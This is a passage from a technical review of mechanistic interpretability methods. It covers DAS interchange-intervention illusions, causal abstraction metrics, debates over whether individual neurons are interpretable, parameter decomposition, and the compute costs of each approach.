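| Third neuron | $(1,\ 0,\ 5)$ | 5 |
| Component along $(1,\ 1,\ 0)/\sqrt2$ | $(3,\ 2,\ 1)$ | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal direction in the last row works as well as patching the third neuron. The direction combines a disconnected neuron, which differs between the two runs but cannot affect the output, with a dormant neuron, which could affect the output but never changes. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected neuron to change the dormant one.

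Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the position of the names in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but seems to contribute little to the task. Patching one direction in its neurons reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, whereas patching all of its neurons increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this space are disconnected, because the matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768. The researchers consider the residual stream a safer place to search, and they found a direction there that further experiments supported.

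Whether the diagonal is an illusion depends partly on how one divides up the network. In the toy example with input 1, the diagonal contributes 1 to the output, the opposite diagonal $(1,\ -1,\ 0)/\sqrt2$ contributes −1, and the third neuron contributes 1. One can say that the third neuron produces the output while the two diagonals cancel, or equally that the first diagonal produces it while the other two contributions cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, but reply that in real models such a redescription would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains a pair of real signals that happen to cancel.

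In a 2024 response, several developers of DAS argued, according to Sutter and colleagues, that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace and depend on the definition of causality. The dispute is about whether a direction belongs to the mechanism if other activations normally cancel its effect, which measuring the size of the effect cannot settle.

*Whose Effect Is It?* proposes comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation vector. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and $w$ the gradient of the output measure. If the rest of the network is roughly linear, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by

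$$e(d) = (d^\top w)(d^\top \Delta)$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign. In the toy network's first two neurons, the diagonals have effects of 4 and −4, so patching both neurons has no effect.

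DAS often selects directions with inflated effects because its usual training loss keeps falling as the effect grows. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small open model, intervening on a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across 14 models, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess. Comparing a direction's effect with that of replacing the input takes little compute and exposes inflated effects, but an effect of the right size can still come from the wrong direction.

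### Several circuits and several algorithms

Even without complex maps or dormant pathways, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that, in small networks, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, several algorithms could align with the same network, and a single algorithm could align with different subspaces. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe this as a many-to-many relationship between circuits and algorithms.

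Two descriptions of a network can pass the same tests without conflicting. Suppose a network checks whether exactly one of two bits, $a$ and $b$, is 1. It has hidden neurons $h_1 = a + b$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, and it answers "yes" when $h_1 - 2h_2$ is positive. The second neuron represents "both bits are 1". The first could represent "at least one bit is 1" or "the number of bits that are 1". Both descriptions correctly predict the answer after every swap of either neuron, and they are compatible because one is just a less detailed version of the other. Algorithms that disagree about the intermediate steps are a more serious problem, because explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, assumes that the model has one underlying explanation to match. If several algorithms pass every available test, researchers need another reason to prefer one, such as its simplicity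 or its predictions on new kinds of input.

### Testing what an explanation leaves out

Some wrong explanations pass only because the tests are too narrow. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, replaces activations with values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. Suppose a model adds $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, and the hypothesis is that one location holds only $X + Y$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the researcher can copy in that location's activation from (0, 3, 8), because $X + Y$ is 3 for both inputs. The output should remain 6. If it becomes 5, the location may hold only $X$, and if it becomes 11, the location may also carry $Z$. The researcher also replaces activations that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis.

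Causal scrubbing can reveal information that a hypothesis omits, and this form of it uses no trained map that could supply the answer. But like an interchange intervention on the whole location, it cannot distinguish a location that stores a sum from one that stores the two numbers separately. A hypothesis on which every detail of the input is relevant also passes trivially, because it permits no replacements.

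To find out which tests detect wrong explanations, researchers need systems whose correct explanations they already know. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) uses ten such systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a 1970s microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a known program. It compares more than 30 metrics on correct explanations and deliberately broken ones. Only some of the metrics based on causal abstraction, and none of the others, reliably separated the two.

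In six further experiments, each broken explanation either matched the correct one in ordinary observations or failed only under particular interventions. IIA missed four of the six. It checks only the final output, so it can overlook errors in intermediate variables, and it does not test parts of the system that the explanation omits. Méloux and colleagues propose measuring the average violation of the equation for exact abstraction:

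$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the translated state of the system and the values the explanation predicts. The interventions $i$ include random changes to the omitted parts, which should have no effect if the explanation is right to omit them. This causal abstraction error (CAE) detected all six failures, but it missed two when the interventions did not include these changes.

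CAE often needed only about 30 interventions to detect a wrong explanation. The number depends mainly on how rarely the explanation fails. One explanation of compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. Detecting this error with 95% reliability took about 2.5 interventions per token, or 25 for a sequence of ten.

CAE is less practical than IIA for language models because it requires an explicit translation from activations to the algorithm's values, whereas IIA only requires copying activations from another run. Méloux and colleagues wrote the translations for their ten systems by hand. They also acknowledge that CAE only evaluates the map it is given, so someone could still make the map complex enough to pass.

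### Certifying a score

An IIA or circuit score is an average over a sample of inputs and interventions, so it can also be wrong by chance. By a standard bound, estimating a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 runs. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the result every hundred runs and stops when it looks good will overstate the score.

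In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, because the same explanation can do well on one set of interventions and badly on another. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a small image classifier that kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each of these neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, but when the chance was 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time.

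On the Mary and John task, Asiaee certified that circuits of 3 to 13 heads each recover at least 90% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, using 102 to 118 prompts per circuit. The three-head circuit passed almost as quickly as the largest, even though it contained only name movers and so could not explain how the model decides which name to copy. A certificate rules out bad luck and selective stopping, but Asiaee notes that it cannot show that the score measures the right thing.

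### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an algorithm, which doesn't require finding a unique algorithm for either. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then measure how closely the representations in different models match after a linear transformation. If a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model, the two models probably share an algorithm. The resulting score ranges from 0 to 1.

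The first test used transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, built to follow six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the Mary and John task, earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

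If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one, but the method does not supply that explanation. It also needs a circuit for each model, to determine which components can safely change, and its similarity measure captures only linear relationships between representations.

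## Neurons and weight components as alternative units

Researchers have to train SAEs, transcoders and learned subspaces, and the results may differ from what the model does. Some prefer units already in the weights. In 2025 and 2026, several groups returned to MLP neurons, which much of the field had abandoned because it considered them polysemantic. Others split the weight matrices into components that need not match individual neurons.

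### Estimates of how many neurons have one job

In many current models, each neuron multiplies two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top h)\,(u^\top h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the vector that enters the MLP, and $g$ and $u$ are two learned directions. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream. If $g^\top h = 3$ and $u^\top h = 2$, the activation is 5.7. If $u^\top h$ is −2, the activation is −5.7, and the neuron adds the opposite vector. If $g^\top h$ is −3, the activation is below 0.3 in magnitude for both values of $u^\top h$. A neuron can thus act strongly in two opposite directions, called its poles.

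Cammarata, of Goodfire, estimates in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary but reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Earlier studies reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and more modern models. The measures also differed, so the three figures don't show how much the neurons themselves have changed.

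The offshoots matter because they can look like unrelated functions. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and argues that it also explains most of the early evidence for superposition.

### What counts as one job

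The 90% depends on how weak an activation the researcher counts. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. Suppose such a neuron activates at 8 to 10 on five passages about the Titanic, 2 to 4 on 45 about other voyages, and nearly zero on 950 more. A researcher who counts only activations above half the maximum finds one job. If they count the top 5% instead, only a tenth of the passages are about the Titanic, and they might report two related jobs or one called "voyages".

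Cammarata discusses these choices and warns against treating the figure as precise. In small samples examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. Some apparent second functions were artifacts of the tool, which looked only at the text before each token and so did not show that the Titanic neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

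Counting poles also gives a higher share of units with a single job than counting neurons does, because a neuron with one job at each pole may have two jobs altogether. If the poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have a single main job at each pole.

A neuron can also be defined by what it writes instead of what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention that name.

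Since a neuron's vector $w$ is fixed, the neuron would write two unrelated concepts at once if $w$ promoted both. Using the J-lens to read the vectors, Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

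These results are encouraging for explaining what a neuron contributes to an answer, but less helpful for detection. The "John" neuron has a single effect on the output, but someone using it to detect requests about password cracking would also pick up passages about the Gospels. Whether it is polysemantic depends on whether the researcher wants to explain its effect on the output or the inputs that activate it.

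### Weak activations

Ignoring weak activations would be reasonable if the model performed about as well without them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, the experts (alternative MLP blocks) chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. They kept the 320 most strongly activated neurons for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

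A small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued in the context of SAEs that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, loss falls with roughly the 0.05 power of training compute. By that rule, a 2.9% rise in loss is like training with a little over half the compute, since $1.029^{20} \approx 1.77$. This conversion is only rough because the rule comes from older and much smaller models.

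Even so, the neurons compare well with SAEs. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tigges and colleagues intervened in every layer, and the model's predictions worsened much less, but they kept 320 units per layer, more than most SAEs use for a token.

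Their figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The largest has 36 times as many neurons, however, so it still had to keep about 20 times as many as the smallest.

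| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

An explanation that lists 286,000 neurons for one token is too long for a person to read. In this sense, larger models are harder to explain, even though a larger part of them is idle at any moment. The result does not contradict the 90% estimate, because a model could use many neurons on every token even if each neuron had a single function. The researchers plan a separate study to test that estimate.

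They also question how Goodfire counted active neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. Once the shared expert is included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together instead of layer by layer, 12% must be kept to stay within the same loss.

Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look specialised because the router, which chooses the experts, sends similar tokens to the same expert. If an expert received only computer code, all its neurons would look like code neurons. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent specialisation in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's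 model, whose router depends much less on what the token is. Sorting cannot explain Cammarata's figure for Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model and has no router.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's function by the circuit around it. They trace which earlier parts of the model activate the neuron and which later neurons use its output, and group similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron for "Colorado" had a rare mode for "tornado", and the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

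AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways.

- **Detection:** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation:** The researchers removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
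- **Synthesis:** A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is easy with random text because even a description as vague as "places in the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from most other text. Simulation is more demanding because the predicted values have to work inside the model, token by token. Synthesis tests whether the description captures something that strongly activates the neuron, but a description could pass while omitting something else that activates it, such as "tornado".

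testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the results would hold on stranger inputs, such as jailbreaks, nonsense, or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers care most about behaviour that ordinary text does not elicit. The post also proposes a minimum standard, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

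Neurons have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. SAE latents also did worse than simple probes at detection, but using neurons doesn't require training an SAE.

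### Circuits of neurons

A description of one neuron does not show how neurons work together. In work that first appeared in 2025, Arora and colleagues built circuits from neurons and compared them with circuits of SAE latents. Marks and colleagues had found that circuits built from single entries of activation vectors were much larger than circuits built from latents. Arora and colleagues attribute this difference to two choices.

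One change Arora and colleagues made was to use the neurons themselves. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, the vector produced after the matrix $W_2$ mixes the neurons together. Because the network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, training is more likely to give distinct roles to individual neurons than to entries of the output. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this change made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

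Arora and colleagues also had to choose how to estimate each neuron's importance. Averaging gradients over several points takes many backward passes and can be noisy. They instead used RelP, a version of attribution patching that needs only one backward pass and treats the nonlinear parts of the calculation as constants for a given prompt.

RelP also corrects for double counting. When a neuron multiplies two numbers to get an activation of 5.7, the usual calculation credits each number with the full 5.7, because the activation would be zero if either number were zero. RelP halves the gradient at the multiplication, so each number gets 2.85 and the two shares add up to 5.7.

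With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness. Completeness here means that ablating only the circuit destroys the behaviour, a simpler test than the one Wang and colleagues proposed. The neuron circuits contained no error nodes and were as small as circuits made of latents from an SAE with eight latents for each entry in the vector. The finding also held when the researchers estimated importance without matched pairs of prompts.

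They then repeated the experiment on state capitals that Lindsey and colleagues had done with a cross-layer transcoder. In the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. The two studies used different models and different units, which makes it less likely that the intermediate step is an artifact of the transcoder.

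The counts of 200 and 286,000 neurons are compatible because the smaller covers only the choice between "is" and "are", a small part of predicting text, whereas the larger covers everything a model does on a token. The smaller count also leaves out attention. RelP takes the attention patterns as given, as attribution graphs do, so a neuron circuit found this way cannot explain why a head attends to the subject of the sentence rather than a nearer noun.

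### How other researchers responded

Cammarata's essay drew wide attention and some sharp criticism, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' internals, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

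All three responded before Goodfire published its ablations and description tests in November. Those experiments partly answer Potts, since they replace impressions of neurons with measurements. They do not answer Hilton, because correct labels for 90% of the poles would still not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

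### From neurons to other pieces of the weights

A neuron is also a piece of the weights. It consists of the weights that determine when it is active and the vector it writes, and adding up these pieces for all the neurons gives the MLP's weight matrices exactly. The sparsity tests measure how many of these pieces a model needs on each token. Parameter decomposition methods search for a different way to divide the weights that might require fewer pieces per token.

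Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. They write all of a network's parameters $\theta$ as a sum of components:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

Each $P_c$ assigns a number to every parameter in the network, though most of these numbers can be zero. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them for any one input, and each should be simple. A component is simple if its matrices have low rank, meaning that they read from and write to few directions.

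The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows how the conditions work together. Its weight matrix was

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

One could split $W$ into its two rows, one for each entry of the stored vector, or into its three columns, one for each feature. Both splits add up to $W$, and every piece has rank one. The splits differ in how many pieces each input needs.

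| Active feature | Rows needed | Columns needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 1 |

The columns do better, although there are more of them. The method can therefore separate features that share dimensions, which neurons or other single entries cannot do. If all three features were always active together, there would be no reason to prefer the columns.

Training starts from random components and repeats these steps:

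1. Run the original network on an input and estimate each component's effect on the output, by multiplying the component by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.
2. Keep the components with the largest estimated effects, add them together and run the network with only those weights.
3. Adjust the components to bring this output closer to the original one, to bring the sum of all components closer to the original weights, and to make the active components simpler.

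The method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including features in superposition and computations spread over multiple layers. It was impractical for larger networks. Each component has as many parameters as the whole network, the results are sensitive to training settings, and the gradient estimates can fail for the same reasons as in attribution patching.

### Random masks

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems later in 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition. They split each weight matrix separately into subcomponents of rank one:

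$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$, so storing it takes two vectors instead of a copy of the network. Small additional networks learn to predict how important each subcomponent is for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. This replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed number of active components. Given an importance $g_c$, training multiplies the subcomponent by

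$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on. One with importance 0 gets a random strength, and the output should stay the same whatever that strength is. A penalty on the importances pushes them towards 0.

In the example, suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The second and third columns multiply zeros, so their importance can fall to 0 without changing the output. If the first column's importance fell to 0.5, the stored vector would vary between $(0.5,\ 0)$ and $(1,\ 0)$ instead of staying at $(1,\ 0)$. Training would therefore raise that column's importance back towards 1.

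Random scaling is a stricter test than switching unneeded parts off. Suppose two subcomponents contain equal and opposite weights. They cancel when both are on, so removing both changes nothing and the pair goes undetected. Scaling them by different random amounts leaves a remainder that affects the output. This rules out decompositions that add up to the right weights but contain pieces the network does not use.

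Rank-one subcomponents are often too small to be whole mechanisms, so researchers have to group them afterwards. Mayner's work at Goodfire, *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared measures for deciding which subcomponents belong together, keeping the decomposition method fixed. Grouping subcomponents that are important on the same inputs (coactivation) recovered the known mechanisms of a small network better than grouping them by how they affect the output, which Mayner had predicted would do best. Coactivation was also preferred to two more elaborate measures on a language model with 67 million parameters.

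This grouping step brings back some of the freedom that working from the weights was supposed to remove. Two researchers could start from the same subcomponents and report different mechanisms because they grouped them differently. Unlike the small network, the language model has no published list of correct mechanisms, so it is a weaker test of the grouping.

### Problems of SAEs that weight components could avoid

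An SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained, so circuits built from its latents need error nodes. Weight components that sum to the original weights leave no such remainder when all of them are active. Running only the important components can still change the output, but whatever is missing belongs to other components, which a researcher can inspect.

Weight components should also avoid the unfaithful shortcuts that Olah found in transcoders. In Olah's example, one latent memorised a repeated input and made each output depend on all three active inputs. A weight decomposition might merge the three mechanisms if they were always needed together, but the merged component would still consist of the original weights. If the second input fell from 1 to 0.9, only the second output would change, as in the original network.

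Absorption is harder with weight components for a similar reason. An SAE can copy the "starts with S" direction into its latent for "short" without worsening reconstruction. If a weight component for "short" copied the mechanism that detects an initial S, the components would add up to more than the original weights, and another component would have to cancel the excess. The random masks penalise such cancellation.

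Components can also have several dimensions, so one component could handle the whole circle representing the weekdays. They can span several layers and include the matrices that determine attention patterns. Neurons do not cover these matrices, and attribution graphs originally held the attention patterns fixed.

Other problems would remain. The importances depend on the inputs used in training, so mechanisms that always occur together in those inputs may look like one mechanism. Researchers still have to work out what each component does, and different training runs might find different decompositions. The evidence also comes from models of very different sizes. Mayner's language model has 67 million parameters, about as many as the smallest models in the SAE experiments, whereas Goodfire's neuron studies cover models thousands of times larger.

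## What each approach costs

A researcher can study neurons as soon as a model exists, whereas parameter decomposition requires a long training run first. To compare the approaches fairly, it helps to separate four costs:

- one-off training of a tool, such as a dictionary of latents
- computation for each prompt or question that someone studies
- computation added to every token when the model is in use
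- labour, by people or AI agents

A model about the size of Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries. At two operations per parameter, a forward pass takes about 16 billion operations per token.

### Added computation in use

A linear probe multiplies 4,096 activations by 4,096 weights and adds up the results. This takes about 8,000 operations, or one two-millionth of the forward pass. Adding a steering vector takes about 4,000.

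An SAE encoder with 131,072 latents does as much work as 131,072 probes:

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 \approx 1.07 \text{ billion}$$

Running an encoder at one layer takes about 7% of the computation of a forward pass. Running encoders at all 32 layers takes 34 billion operations, slightly more than two forward passes. At two bytes per weight, the 32 encoders occupy 34 GB of memory, about twice as much as the model itself.

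Calculating a single latent takes only as much compute as running a probe, because the rest of the encoder can be skipped. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) built classifiers for Gemma 2 9B from about four latents each. Each classifier needed about 14,000 multiplications per token, compared with 59 million for a full encoder with 16,384 latents. The paper also measured the model's throughput with up to 1,000 monitors running at once. When the monitors read all 42 layers, the model kept 80–85% of its normal throughput with full SAE encoders or small neural-network probes, 95–96% with logistic regression, and 97–98% with the classifiers built from selected latents.

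Even a full encoder takes much less compute than classical sparse coding, which searches for the best combination of latents separately for each vector. O'Neill and Klindt describe the encoder as a way to avoid this search, with some loss of accuracy. If the search took 100 steps and each step multiplied by the dictionary twice, it would use about 215 billion operations per token, about as many as 13 forward passes.

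### Computation for each question

Exact patching takes much more compute in larger models because the number of edges grows much faster than the number of components. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. Counted the same way, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about 1.6 million. Patching each edge takes one forward pass, so testing all 1.6 million on a 14-token prompt takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations.

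Attribution patching takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The backward pass here takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and combining the results for every edge takes slightly less than another. The total is about four forward passes, compared with 1.6 million for patching every edge exactly. A researcher could then patch the 1,000 most promising edges exactly and still use less than a thousandth of the compute needed to patch them all.

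Attribution graphs fall between these extremes. If each of the 32 layers has 50 active latents per token, a 14-token prompt has 22,400 active latents. Finding the inputs to each one takes a backward pass through half the layers on average, so a full graph takes about as much compute as 11,000 forward passes. Researchers can reduce this by tracing only the most influential latents. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* warns that the computational demands of such work can grow very large for bigger models, and suggests dictionaries of about 16,000 latents per layer instead of 262,000.

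Fitting an alignment map with distributed alignment search (DAS) requires many runs for a single variable. Suppose a researcher trains on 10,000 pairs of 50-token prompts, with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair. Training at one location then takes $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Searching 32 layers at five token positions raises the total to about $4 \times 10^{18}$. Each additional variable requires another search.

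### Training budgets

The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token also applies to training an SAE. An SAE with 131,072 latents has 1.07 billion parameters in its encoder and decoder, so training it on 8 billion tokens takes about $5 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Running the model to produce the activations takes another $1.3 \times 10^{20}$, for a total of about $1.8 \times 10^{20}$. One run can supply activations for every layer, so training an SAE at each of the 32 layers takes about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, including that run.

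*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives timings for an SAE of this width. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activation vectors in 45 milliseconds, so 8 billion vectors would take about 195 chip-hours. Storing that many vectors from one place in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 TiB. The team still found it at least ten times cheaper to keep activations for 10 to 100 days than to regenerate them.

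Training the 32 SAEs in the example would add only about 0.25% to the compute for training the model, which would take about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations on 15 trillion tokens. Sharkey and colleagues expected dictionaries for a whole model to take a lot of compute compared with the model's own training, because they usually have more parameters. The SAEs in the example have about 34 billion parameters, four times as many as the model, but they train on far fewer tokens.

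A public suite takes much more computing to build because it offers many alternatives. Gemma Scope contains more than 2,000 SAEs of different widths and sparsities, trained at three places per layer. Lieberum and colleagues used about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that this was about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. For the next version, which covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

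Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) scale worse than single-layer transcoders because each latent needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. For a 32-layer model with 16,384 latents per layer, separate transcoders have 4.3 billion parameters in total, whereas a CLT has 37.6 billion. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples a CLT's size. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation by skipping inactive latents and starting from dictionaries already trained on single layers, but it still trained CLTs only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

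Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question how much of this training is necessary. Training a transcoder for one layer took them about three hours on an H200 GPU. In 13 public transcoders, they found that many of the learned latents closely matched a single MLP neuron the model already contained. The latents matched these neurons in what they read, what they wrote and when they were active. In the later layers, such latents often accounted for about half of all activity or more.

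Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, and found a suitable transcoder latent for 75.6% of the phrases but a suitable neuron for almost none. But once they had trained one extra matrix per layer to correct the output, a small number of neurons per token preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoder did. For the example model, this matrix would have 17 million weights, compared with 134 million in a transcoder with 16,384 latents. Neurons are therefore the better choice for many circuits in later layers, while a transcoder may be worth the extra weights for very specific concepts or for early layers.

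Parameter decomposition has the least certain memory and compute requirements. In the first version, each component is as large as the model, so 1,000 components for the 8-billion-parameter model would take up 16 TB. Each update also took two forward and two backward passes, as Sharkey explained in Filan's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a later version with much smaller subcomponents to decompose a language model with 67 million parameters. Training the decomposition took 13.1 billion tokens, 26 times as many as training the transcoders they compared it with and a quarter as many as training the model itself. If as many tokens were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model, one forward and one backward pass on each would take $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The actual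 total would be several times higher, because each update also searches for combinations of ablations that break the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only the weights relevant to a narrow set of texts, which might take substantially less compute.

### Labour and AI agents

Language models now do much of the labelling. Bushnaq and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write labels for 10,000 subcomponents, using up to 30 passages for each. At five minutes per label, a person would have needed more than 800 hours. McDougall and colleagues also used a language model instead of human raters to score how interpretable their latents are.

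These labels are easy to produce, but Spanioli and David warn that the automatic descriptions of public latents are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong, so readers can misunderstand a classifier even when its rule is fully explicit.

Tracing how the parts work together has been harder to automate. Bushnaq and colleagues still followed their circuits by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues grouped the latents in attribution graphs by hand. When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools, it included graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that one graph in four gave them a satisfying explanation. If reading a graph takes three hours, each explanation takes 12 hours of labour on average, while computing the four graphs takes less than a minute on a modern GPU.

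AI agents already do some of this work, as in the neuron experiments of Tigges and colleagues, and more capable agents should miss fewer clues than the one in *AuditBench* did. But agents also make the competing methods less work, since a language model can write the labelled examples for a steering vector with very little human effort, so it is not clear that automation gives any one unit an advantage. Automation should help most where a quick experiment can reveal an agent's errors, for instance when the agent proposes an algorithm that interchange interventions can test.

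### The costs side by side

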